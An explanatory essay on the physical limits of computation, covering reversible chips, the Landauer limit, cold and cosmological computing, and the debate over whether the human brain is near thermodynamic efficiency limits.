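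Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results. A program can save memory by clearing these results in stages, but it then has to repeat some of the work.

Reversible circuits also have to run slowly to save energy. *RENESIS* estimates that the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a circuit running at half speed uses about half the energy for each operation. Four such circuits would use as much power as one at full speed and do twice as much work. This helps with tasks that many machines can share, but a single chain of reasoning would take twice as long. A reversible machine therefore couldn't easily run Vinge's human-level mind at a very high clock speed while using very little energy.

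Even a reversible computer has to erase some information. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on how civilisations might compute in the far future, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out that correcting an error is irreversible. A computer can move the unwanted information into a spare bit, but it has to erase that bit before using it again. Creating new blank memory also takes energy.

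Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that gates have a best speed, because a slower gate loses less energy to friction but allows more time for errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate taking t nanoseconds loses 100/t to friction and t/10,000 to error correction, in multiples of the Landauer limit. A gate that takes 1 nanosecond then loses about 100 times the limit. The loss is smallest at 1,000 nanoseconds, where it is a fifth of the limit, and it rises again for slower gates.

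### Reversible chips up to 2026

In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic as a way to save energy. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have since built test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

These chips use ordinary transistors, but their power supply raises and lowers the voltage gradually and takes most of the charge back for the next cycle. Between cycles it stores the energy in an inductor, usually a coil of wire. DeBenedictis thinks the inductor has been the main obstacle. About as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and nearly all of it must return through the inductor. If the inductor loses a tenth of the energy in each cycle, the chip can't save more than 90% of the energy,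 however efficient its logic is.

He proposes inductors made from superconducting films, which store energy in the motion of electrons and fit into less space. By his calculations, one layer of film would be enough for Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvins. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. The estimates come from a planning method, and nobody has yet built these versions of the chips.

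The London company Vaire Computing has come closest to a working product. In May, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* the company's claim that early tests suggested it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, though no one had independently verified this. In August the company tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and is now at Vaire, said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself.

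Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, a very simple logic circuit that adds numbers, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, 1.41 is a saving of 29%, close to the 30% figure. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and would concentrate on the logic in its second chip.

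A 30% saving is still far from the theoretical estimates for reversible computing cited by FirstPrinciples, which go up to 4,000 times the efficiency of ordinary chips. FirstPrinciples also reports that Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the slow switching a drawback. Engineers could compensate by packing more chips into the same space, since these chips produce less heat, but that would cost more.

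Ordinary chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires, and Ice River saves some of that excess, so it doesn't show that a whole computer can go below the limit. But the limit isn't what currently holds reversible chips back. Sandia, a US national laboratory that also works on reversible circuits, argues in *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* that supercomputers will eventually need such circuits because easier ways to save energy will run out.

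### Running computers cold

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 3 kelvins is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. On Earth, however, a cold computer needs a refrigerator to pump its heat out into a warm room. Even an ideal refrigerator needs T<sub>room</sub>/T<sub>cold</sub> − 1 joules of work for each joule it removes. Adding this work to the minimum energy for the erasure gives exactly kT<sub>room</sub> ln 2, the same as the minimum for erasing the bit at room temperature.

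*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that stores a bit in a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of electric current in a superconductor. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports that switching the bit takes an estimated five times the Landauer limit at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvins. That is roughly 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> joules, well below the limit at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, bringing the total to about 1.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules, or five times the limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more, and Amir notes that cooling considerably shrinks the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

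Cooling can still save energy in a machine that operates well above the limit. DeBenedictis expects that chips at low temperatures could run on 0.4 volts instead of 1 volt. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so it would fall to 16%. If this worked at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the total including the energy used by an ideal refrigerator would be 62% of the room-temperature figure. At 4 kelvins and the same voltage, the total would be 12 times the room-temperature figure.

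### Waiting for a colder universe

A computer in deep space could run cold without a refrigerator. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang that fills space is now at about 3 kelvins, and it cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues used this cooling to suggest why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Advanced civilisations may have spread through space early on, gathered resources and then gone dormant until computing takes less energy. They call this "aestivation", the term for sleeping through a hot summer.

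In about 1.4 trillion years, the cosmic background radiation will reach its final temperature of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvins. It won't cool further, because the accelerating expansion of the universe produces radiation at that temperature. A joule of energy could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the energy in the Earth's mass could then power more computation than the energy in the mass of the whole observable universe could today.

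They don't expect a civilisation to obtain the full gain. At the final temperature, a machine with a radius of about 160 million light-years would take 10<sup>17</sup> years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Cooling memory below about 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvins would also bring little benefit, because most errors would then come from quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. They consider a machine at this temperature more realistic, and it would do about 300 million times as many erasures per joule as one at 3 kelvins.

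Bennett and colleagues replied that the argument by Sandberg and colleagues depends on an unstated assumption, that a computer must send its entropy into the background radiation. It could instead send it into any object that isn't already in its most disordered state. Erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between an object's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. Each k ln 2 of negentropy allows one erasure, whatever the temperature of the background.

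Suppose a civilisation has one litre of water at 77 °C and another at 27 °C. An ideal engine running between them could power the erasures and move the memory's entropy into the water. The civilisation could erase about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits before both litres reached 52 °C. The water would still contain all its original energy. The civilisation could save it for a colder age, when the temperature difference between the water and the background would be more useful, so it would have lost nothing by computing early.

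Waiting does pay once everything within reach has the same temperature. From then on, a civilisation can only use the difference between its own matter and the cooling background. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of erasures this allows is

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (r − 1 − ln r).

C is the amount of heat that warms the matter by one kelvin, and r is the matter's temperature divided by that of the background. The last bracket is about 6.7 when r is 10 and about 94 when r is 100. A civilisation that begins when r is 10 cools its matter to the background's temperature and gets almost no more computing from the slow cooling that follows. If it waits until r is 100, it gets 14 times as much computing in total.

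Even then, it could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated container and using the contents as a new place to put entropy. It would have to wait only once it ran out of matter to build containers with. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling universe is an additional reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

Both sides expect an ambitious civilisation to expand early, but Bennett and colleagues see no reason for it to sleep afterwards. Their argument against the original proposal is persuasive, because today's universe is full of temperature differences and other sources of negentropy. They are less certain about the very distant future, since their model leaves out features of the real universe, such as the falling density of the background radiation. In either case, the negentropy within reach is finite, so it allows only a finite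 number of erasures.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Its gates are reversible, because under quantum mechanics an isolated system changes only in ways that could in principle run backwards. The gates themselves are therefore not subject to the Landauer limit.

The rest of the machine still has to erase information. The qubits must be reset to a known state before each calculation. They are also prone to errors, and the usual correction methods use spare qubits to collect information about those errors. The machine has to reset these spare qubits repeatedly.

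The minimum energy needed to reset qubits is currently very small. A machine that reset 1,000 spare qubits a million times a second would perform a billion erasures a second. With ideal refrigeration, the Landauer limit for this is about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> watts, whereas DeBenedictis cites a heat output of 0.01 to 0.165 watts for the Horse Ridge control chip. For some problems, such as factoring large numbers, a quantum computer needs far fewer steps than the best known methods on an ordinary computer, so it could use less energy. But the minimum energy needed to erase each bit is the same as in any other machine at the same temperature.

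### Learning and control in bits per joule

A superintelligence would use its energy to learn about the world and change it, and a limit on erasure doesn't directly limit either. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures that connect the erasure limit to learning and action.

They measure learning by how many new bits a system stores about the structure of its environment for each joule it uses. They call this stored structure "epiplexity". Suppose a robot is in one of 1,024 mazes, all equally likely as far as it knows. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits, so if the robot does this with certainty using 5 joules, it scores 2 bits per joule.

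Their measure of control uses "empowerment", which is how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, while one whose actions make no difference has zero. Dividing empowerment by the energy the actions use again gives a figure in bits per joule.

Takahashi and Hayashi derive a limit on learning from an earlier result by the physicists Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert, who showed that the entropy a learner produces limits how much information it can take in from data. They combine this with the fact that a learner can't get more information from data about its environment than it gets about the data itself. If a system works in repeated cycles and its memory is as disordered at the end of each cycle as at the start, it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for every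 new bit it learns. Such a system must overwrite something to keep learning in a memory of fixed size.

The condition about cycles is essential. A system supplied with blank memory can copy information into it with reversible gates and release arbitrarily little heat, provided it works slowly enough. The number of bits per joule then has no upper limit. But blank memory is a store of negentropy, and the limit applies again once the calculation includes the energy needed to make it.

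The limit on learning is extremely high. A machine at room temperature that released one watt of heat could learn up to 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits a second, or about 44 billion gigabytes. Takahashi and Hayashi think it plausible that control has a limit of about the same size, but they don't prove it.

Neither quantity measures intelligence, as they make clear. One bit might tell a machine something trivial, such as which of two coins is heavier, or something important, such as which of two reactor designs will explode. A machine can also learn a great deal without being good at achieving goals, and empowerment counts what it could do, whether or not it chooses to do it. The limit leaves open how much a machine can work out from what it already knows, which it could in principle do with reversible logic. It rules out endless gains in bits learned per joule, which is a much narrower claim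 than a ceiling on self-improvement.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) describes several other ratios that researchers have proposed. Perrier compares power use in watts with a score for intelligent behaviour. Fagan defines intelligence as the causal or goal-directed work a system does per unit of irreversible information, rather than per unit of energy used.

Takahashi and Hayashi's own example shows how much such figures depend on the choice of test. They compared two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger model predicts text better, so using it to compress text would save about 0.45 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), or about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. They estimated that training the larger model took 4.4 billion joules more, which gives about 0.1 bits per joule.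 If they had assumed a trillion tokens, the result would have been about 100 bits per joule.

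## Whether the human brain is already near the limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on neural networks and graphics chips, explains why it matters how close the brain is to the physical optimum. If it uses a million times more energy than it needs to, computers that had caught up with it could keep improving for perhaps two more decades at the usual pace, and an intelligence explosion could compress those decades into a much shorter time. If evolution has already brought the brain close to the optimum, a computer that matches it will already have made most of the possible gains in efficiency, and a sudden leap far beyond human ability becomes less likely.

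Cannell thinks the brain is close to the optimum for a computer of its kind, while Yudkowsky thinks it is nowhere near. The argument took place mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and much of it was about what "the limit" means.

### Yudkowsky's estimate

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a mind as capable as a human one with less computation than the brain uses, partly because biology is inefficient, especially at complicated functions that evolved recently. When a nerve fibre carries a signal, charged atoms called ions flow through its membrane, and the cell has to pump thousands of them back across each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature.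 He compared this with ATP synthase, an enzyme more than 1.5 billion years old that makes the molecule cells use as fuel and may be close to 100% efficient.

Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the figure of half a million, but we can check it by converting it to energy per bit. Physicists usually measure energies this small in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt, or 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules. The Landauer limit is about 0.018 eV at room temperature, which both sides round to 0.02 eV, and only about 3% higher at body temperature. On his estimate, the brain therefore uses roughly 9,000 eV for each bit it has to erase.

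### The energy of a reliable bit

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) replied that Yudkowsky was out of his depth. He argued that the simple Landauer figure leaves out the energy a working computer needs for reliable bits, precise arithmetic and wires.

According to *Brain Efficiency*, erasing a bit at the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 is useless in practice, because the erasure either fails half the time or takes forever. By Cannell's figures, a switch with an energy of 0.02 eV ends up in the wrong state 49% of the time, and one with 0.1 eV 1% of the time. For a highly reliable bit he uses about 1 eV, 50 times the Landauer limit. At room temperature 1 eV is about 39 kT, and a barrier of that height makes accidental flips about 10<sup>17</sup> times rarer than they would be with no barrier.

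*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply to Cannell by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, distinguishes the energy that represents a bit from the energy a machine loses when it erases the bit. If a machine stores a bit with 1 eV and recovers 0.98 eV during erasure, it loses only 0.02 eV. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher now at Vaire. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank assumes in one part of the paper that the machine discards all of a bit's energy, then explains in the next part that it can recover some. Cannell replied that he had also relied on three other sources, including Landauer, and that every conventional computer does discard all of a bit's energy.

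DaemonicSigil then described a way to erase a bit reliably while using little energy. The machine lowers the barrier between the two states and slowly raises the energy of the 1 state. If the particle that stores the bit is in that state, it has time to drift into the 0 state before the machine has used much energy lifting it. In the comments on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Cannell objected that the barrier is itself made of particles. Moving it reliably would mean moving another bit, which the machine would have to keep track of or use about 40 kT to erase. DaemonicSigil replied that the machine moves the barrier in exactly the same way whatever the bit was, so the movement creates no new information to erase.

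DaemonicSigil's answer is more convincing. Landauer's analysis also requires a machine to raise and lower the energies of the two states, and the physicists in Lyon did something similar with their silica bead. Their slowest erasures released only a fraction of the energy of the barrier that held the bit. The experiment doesn't settle the question for computers, because a processor needs a far higher success rate than the bead's, which was about 95%.

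Frank later said that his figure of about 1 eV described conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding its energy. More complicated procedures can in theory come closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses of them ignore the energy needed to run the controls. He thought that only a detailed study of a particular mechanism could show whether it would save energy in practice. The 1 eV figure is therefore an engineering limit, though it applies to nearly every computer in use.

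### The energy of a synapse

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Cannell treats each signal that crosses a synapse as roughly equivalent to multiplying the strength of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Most of the computation in artificial neural networks consists of the same operation.

A synapse does this in analog form, representing the value by the size of a quantity, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane. Random variation in that number limits the precision. If N ions cross on average, the number typically varies by about √N. Telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit value takes roughly 256², or about 65,000, ions or other charge carriers. At 0.1 eV each, the total is about 6,500 eV. Cannell rounds the number of carriers up to 100,000, and DaemonicSigil gives Cannell's result as about 6,000 eV.

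DaemonicSigil replied that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers and then erase those 16 bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, this takes 0.32 eV, less than a ten-thousandth of Cannell's figure. If the brain needs the random noise of analog signals, that wouldn't raise the minimum, because a machine can gain a little energy by absorbing a random bit from its surroundings.

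Cannell called 0.32 eV nonsense because it ignores how engineers build multipliers and how much wiring they need. He has a point, since a circuit that erases only its inputs would have to perform every intermediate step reversibly. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has roughly 320 logic gates. If each gate erases about one bit, the multiplication takes about 6 eV at the Landauer limit, or about 320 eV at Cannell's 1 eV per bit. Even 320 eV is about a twentieth of the analog figure. Wiring would add to it, and *Brain Efficiency* puts 8 bits near the precision at which digital multipliers start to do better than analog ones.

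The analog minimum also depends heavily on how precise a synapse must be. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that suggest an average of around 5 bits. A 5-bit synapse has 32 levels and needs about 1,000 carriers, which lowers the minimum to roughly 100 eV. He expects a smaller reduction in the brain as a whole, because the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

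Both sides also estimate what it takes to imitate a synapse. A mind with a different design might need fewer multiplications to reach the same conclusion, and these calculations can't show how many it would need.

### The energy of wiring

The third part of Cannell's argument is about moving information. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Each tile passes the bit to the next and loses at least one bit's worth of energy. At 1 eV per tile, a one-millimetre wire loses about 100 femtojoules (10<sup>−13</sup> joules) per bit. With a lower voltage and elaborate error correction, the loss falls to about 10 femtojoules.

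These numbers match the losses in real chips, which Cannell took as support for the model. He then applied the model to the brain, which by his figures has about a billion metres of wiring carrying an average of 10 bits per second. The minimum power for that wiring is between 0.1 and 1 watt.

DaemonicSigil answered that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. In DaemonicSigil's example, a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy, and slowing the drive down at the end can recover the energy used to speed it up. Cannell accepted that light can carry signals with very little loss, but he considered optical components too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil replied that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that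 practicality is in any case a matter of engineering, not thermodynamics.

The most telling contributions to a prize contest also concerned wiring. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) invited readers to check the analysis. The organiser had been impressed by it but couldn't judge whether it was correct. The post drew more than a hundred comments. Three months later, the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) named DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr as the four winners. Each received $150, and Cannell himself put up part of the money.

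Byrnes rejected the tile model. He considered a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises along its whole length together. The Landauer limit applies when one part of a system overwrites another, as when copying one bit over another reduces four possible combinations to two. The parts of this wire never hold different bits, so none overwrites another. The objection is strongest for metal wires. A nerve fibre regenerates its signal along its length, which is closer to Cannell's picture, but engineers don't have to copy it.

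Erdil suggested looking for a real cable that would break Cannell's bound, and spxtr found one, a 100-metre coaxial cable with 1 watt of signal power at 5 gigahertz. The cable turns 906 milliwatts into heat, and 94 milliwatts reach the far end. With unavoidable thermal noise included, the standard formula for channel capacity gives a maximum of about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The calculation assumes an ideal receiver, and the cable is far too thick for a chip, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every wire. Spxtr attributed the much higher losses in real chips to various engineering constraints.

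The contest's organiser, a self-described layman, rewarded new technical arguments and didn't rule on who was right overall, so the contest wasn't peer review. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but by the end he was much more sceptical and said the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

The two sets of minimum energies are:

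| Task | Cannell | DaemonicSigil |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit reliably | About 1 eV | About 0.02 eV |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | About 6,000 eV | Less than 0.32 eV |
| Send one bit along 1 mm of wire | About 60,000 to 600,000 eV | No minimum |

### How much energy the brain uses

Comparing the brain with any of these minimums requires an estimate of how many operations it performs, and the estimates differ widely. Yudkowsky recounts that Moravec extrapolated from the retina to about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, and that Kurzweil later used 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At 20 watts, the brain would use about 12 million eV per operation on Moravec's estimate and about 6,000 eV on Kurzweil's. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, assumes 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, which gives an intermediate figure of about 620,000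 eV per operation.

Measurements of single synapses and nerve cells give a similar range. *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems*, a review of brain-inspired hardware, reports 1 to 100 femtojoules (about 6,000 to 600,000 eV) for each event at a synapse. The lower end happens to match Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication, and the upper end is a hundred times higher. The review also describes artificial synapses that use about 0.1 femtojoules (600 eV), well below that minimum. These devices don't necessarily contradict Cannell, because his minimum assumes 8-bit precision and the review counts only the energy of the device's electrical response.

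*Brain activity and cognition* (2015) cites an earlier study of blowflies, which found that processing one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, some 17 million times the Landauer limit. The review equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, but the two figures don't agree. One molecule yields about 0.5 eV in a cell, so 10,000 supply about 5,000 eV, or some 270,000 times the limit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls between the two results.

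Some of the brain's energy has little to do with any particular calculation. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a research review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during demanding mental tasks than at rest. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* cites an energy audit that assigns just 0.1 watts to computing in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. This supports Cannell's view that wiring uses more energy than arithmetic. But 3.5 watts is also 3.5 to 35 times the minimum he estimates for wiring.

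*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reaches a very different conclusion. It estimates that the Landauer limit for the whole brain is 2.37 watts, though it calls this estimate "merely a rough reference". Since the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, it would be 79% efficient, with almost no room for improvement. The calculation treats each new pattern of voltage in the model's neurons as erasing the previous one, and it uses the highest estimate of how much information the patterns contain. At body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per second, or about 10 billion bits per second for each of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons. By Cannell's average, a nerve fibre carries 10 bits per second. The figure of 79% is therefore plausible only if nearly every detail of the voltage matters to thinking.

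The physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote the reply to Sandberg's theory of sleeping civilisations, had considered the same question before the LessWrong dispute began. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* summarises his conversations with Joseph Carlsmith, who was estimating how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Riedel was confident that a brain running on 20 watts can erase no more than about 10<sup>22</sup> bits per second. He also thought it very unlikely that imitating the brain would take more than one FLOP per bit erased, so 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second should be enough to match its abilities. This assumes that a digital computer can simulate what the brain does without much extra work, and he would have found it fairly shocking if it couldn't.

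Riedel expected the true figure to be far lower, and thought it "very unlikely" that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit. Most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without contributing to any computation. Even a nerve that carries a simple command to kick a leg uses much more energy than the Landauer limit requires for the few bits involved, partly because such a complicated system needs redundancy. He noted that in some other cases, biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

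He also said that approaching the limit is an extraordinarily hard engineering problem. People have built special-purpose devices that come close, but no useful computer has. He thought it reasonable to guess that evolution hasn't solved the problem either, even though biology is very efficient at some other tasks. His assessment comes from notes of informal conversations, so it carries less weight than a published analysis. But its main claim depends only on the brain's power supply and the Landauer limit, and the margin is large. At Cannell's 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second, the brain could erase almost 70 million bits per operation before reaching the limit.

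### Two meanings of "the limit"

In the comments on DaemonicSigil's first post, Cannell said his limit was "only for conventional non-exotic irreversible computers". He accepted that reversible computers could eventually do better, but doubted that they would ever be practical at room temperature. When another commenter complained that he often left this condition out, he agreed that he should be more careful.

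In his follow-up post, Cannell offered two readings of Yudkowsky's claim. The first is that the brain is about a million times worse than the best design that makes similar trade-offs. This would put the brain far from the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved in one respect, such as energy use, without getting worse in another, such as size or speed. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky meant this and was wrong. The second reading is that the brain is a million times worse than a theoretical reversible computer. Cannell accepts this but thinks it irrelevant to what anyone will build soon.

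Cannell preferred the first reading because Yudkowsky blamed the pumping of ions and said that biology is "simply not that efficient". Those remarks would be odd in a comparison with a superconducting or optical machine. But Yudkowsky referred to the thermodynamic limit at the brain's temperature, which most naturally means kT ln 2 for each erased bit. This third reading falls between Cannell's two. An irreversible computer could in principle approach this limit by recovering the rest of each bit's energy.

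Measured against Cannell's limit, the brain is fairly efficient, using 5 to 50 times the minimum power. He puts the minimum at 0.1 to 1 watt for synapses and the same again for wiring, a total of 0.2 to 2 watts, and assumes that the brain uses 10 watts. The contest weakened the wiring estimate, and the synapse estimate assumes high-precision analog arithmetic. This leaves only the modest conclusion that a computer is unlikely to use a million times less energy than the brain if it does about as much arithmetic and discards the energy of every bit. At 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a millionfold saving would leave less than 1 eV per operation, about what such a computer needs to erase a single bit.

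If the limit is kT ln 2 per erased bit, Yudkowsky's estimate is about the right order of magnitude. At 620,000 eV, a synaptic operation uses about two million times DaemonicSigil's minimum for a multiplication, or about 100,000 times the 6 eV used by an ordinary multiplier that erases each bit at the Landauer limit. By this measure, the brain is not near the optimum. The size of the gap doesn't show that anyone can close it, though, and Frank's warnings about slow erasure and energy-intensive controls still apply. A fully reversible computer has no fixed minimum energy per operation, so the gap between the brain and that kind of computer has no definite size.

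Cannell argued that he needed only the first of these limits, because he was attacking a specific scenario in which an AI running on ordinary chips rewrites its own code, improves by many orders of magnitude within days, and builds nanotechnology that kills everyone. He compared himself to a physicist who shows that a planned bomb test won't set fire to the atmosphere, and who doesn't have to prove that no future technology could do it.

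The comparison is reasonable for the next generation of chips, but it leaves two gaps. One commenter pointed out that rewriting an AI's code doesn't change how much energy its hardware uses per operation, so thermodynamics can't limit gains from better algorithms. Cannell argues separately that the brain's software is also efficient, but he admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative". Another commenter noted that an AI slightly more capable than people might design much better hardware, in which case a limit on conventional designs would not constrain it for long.

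Cannell doesn't rule out machines surpassing people. He told the same commenters that he expected mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress, leading to a singularity around 2048.

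## Limits on speed, memory and size

A reversible computer can recover almost all the energy it puts into an operation, but it still needs that energy at the start, and the amount limits how fast it can run. Physics also limits how much information fits into a region and how quickly a signal can cross it. The limits on speed and memory are so high that no foreseeable machine would come near them, but the speed of light constrains machines that are far less advanced. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would notice the delay in a signal crossing a large building.

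### How energy limits speed

An observer can reliably tell two states of a quantum system apart only if they are orthogonal, which means that a system in one of them has no chance of turning up as the other in a measurement. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, therefore treat a move between orthogonal states, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1, as one elementary step of a computation. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a minimum for the time t that such a step takes:

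t ≥ πħ / 2E.

Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> for each joule. Margolus and Levitin give half this rate for long computations, because a system that keeps moving to new states needs twice as long for each step as one that alternates between two.

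The theorem holds because each part of a quantum state oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The system reaches an orthogonal state when the parts have drifted far enough out of step, which takes longer with less energy. For a system with average energy E, the fastest case is an equal combination of a part with zero energy and a part with energy 2E. After the minimum time, one part is half a turn ahead of the other, and the new state is orthogonal to the old one. An earlier limit used the spread of a system's energies instead of the average. It did not rule out very fast changes at modest average energy, because the spread can still be enormous.

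Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the limit. If ten logic gates share the energy of one, each runs at a tenth of the speed, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. He argued that a machine of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is 2πħ, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for a kilogram. He assumed that the machine could use its whole mass as signal energy, and that the uncertainty principle requires an energy of at least h/t to send a bit in time t. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Seth Lloyd, 2000) notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle and of overlooking that several states can share the same energy. Landauer, whom Sandberg (1999) quotes in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*,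 complained that anyone could write E = h/t on a napkin and call it a fundamental limit, and he objected to people publishing such claims. Bremermann's limit was still close, at exactly a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin limit for the same mass.

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinguishable (orthogonal) state, but this doesn't by itself limit computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer doesn't have to reach such a state at every step. In his design, the machine's state spreads over many stages of the computation, so each gate changes it only slightly. The whole computation passes through about three orthogonal states, however many gates it has, and takes roughly the theorem's minimum time for flipping a single bit.

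The clock that keeps these stages in order needs at least one qubit per gate, so a long computation requires a large machine. Jordan concluded that a true speed limit also depends on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats this point. The figure of 2E/πħ holds for machines that reach a distinguishable state at every step, as ordinary computers do.

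### How much information fits into a region

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits. This limit, the Bekenstein bound, comes to 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits per kilogram for each metre of radius. It applies to an isolated region and also rests on the uncertainty principle. Nobody can distinguish two states whose positions and momenta are too similar, so a finite region with finite energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. By Sandberg's figures, a hydrogen atom could hold no more than about 4 million bits, and a proton no more than 44.

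The Bekenstein bound for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Ordinary matter stays far below this bound, and only black holes reach it. Sandberg describes a proposed molecular memory that would use about ten atoms per bit and store roughly 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits in a litre.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd asked what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if the laws of physics were its only constraint. By E = mc², a kilogram corresponds to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, about the energy of 21 million tonnes of TNT. If the computer used all of this energy for logical operations, it could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> of them per second. According to Science News' *Going to digital extremes*, Lloyd said the limit would apply equally to vacuum tubes, transistors or quarks.

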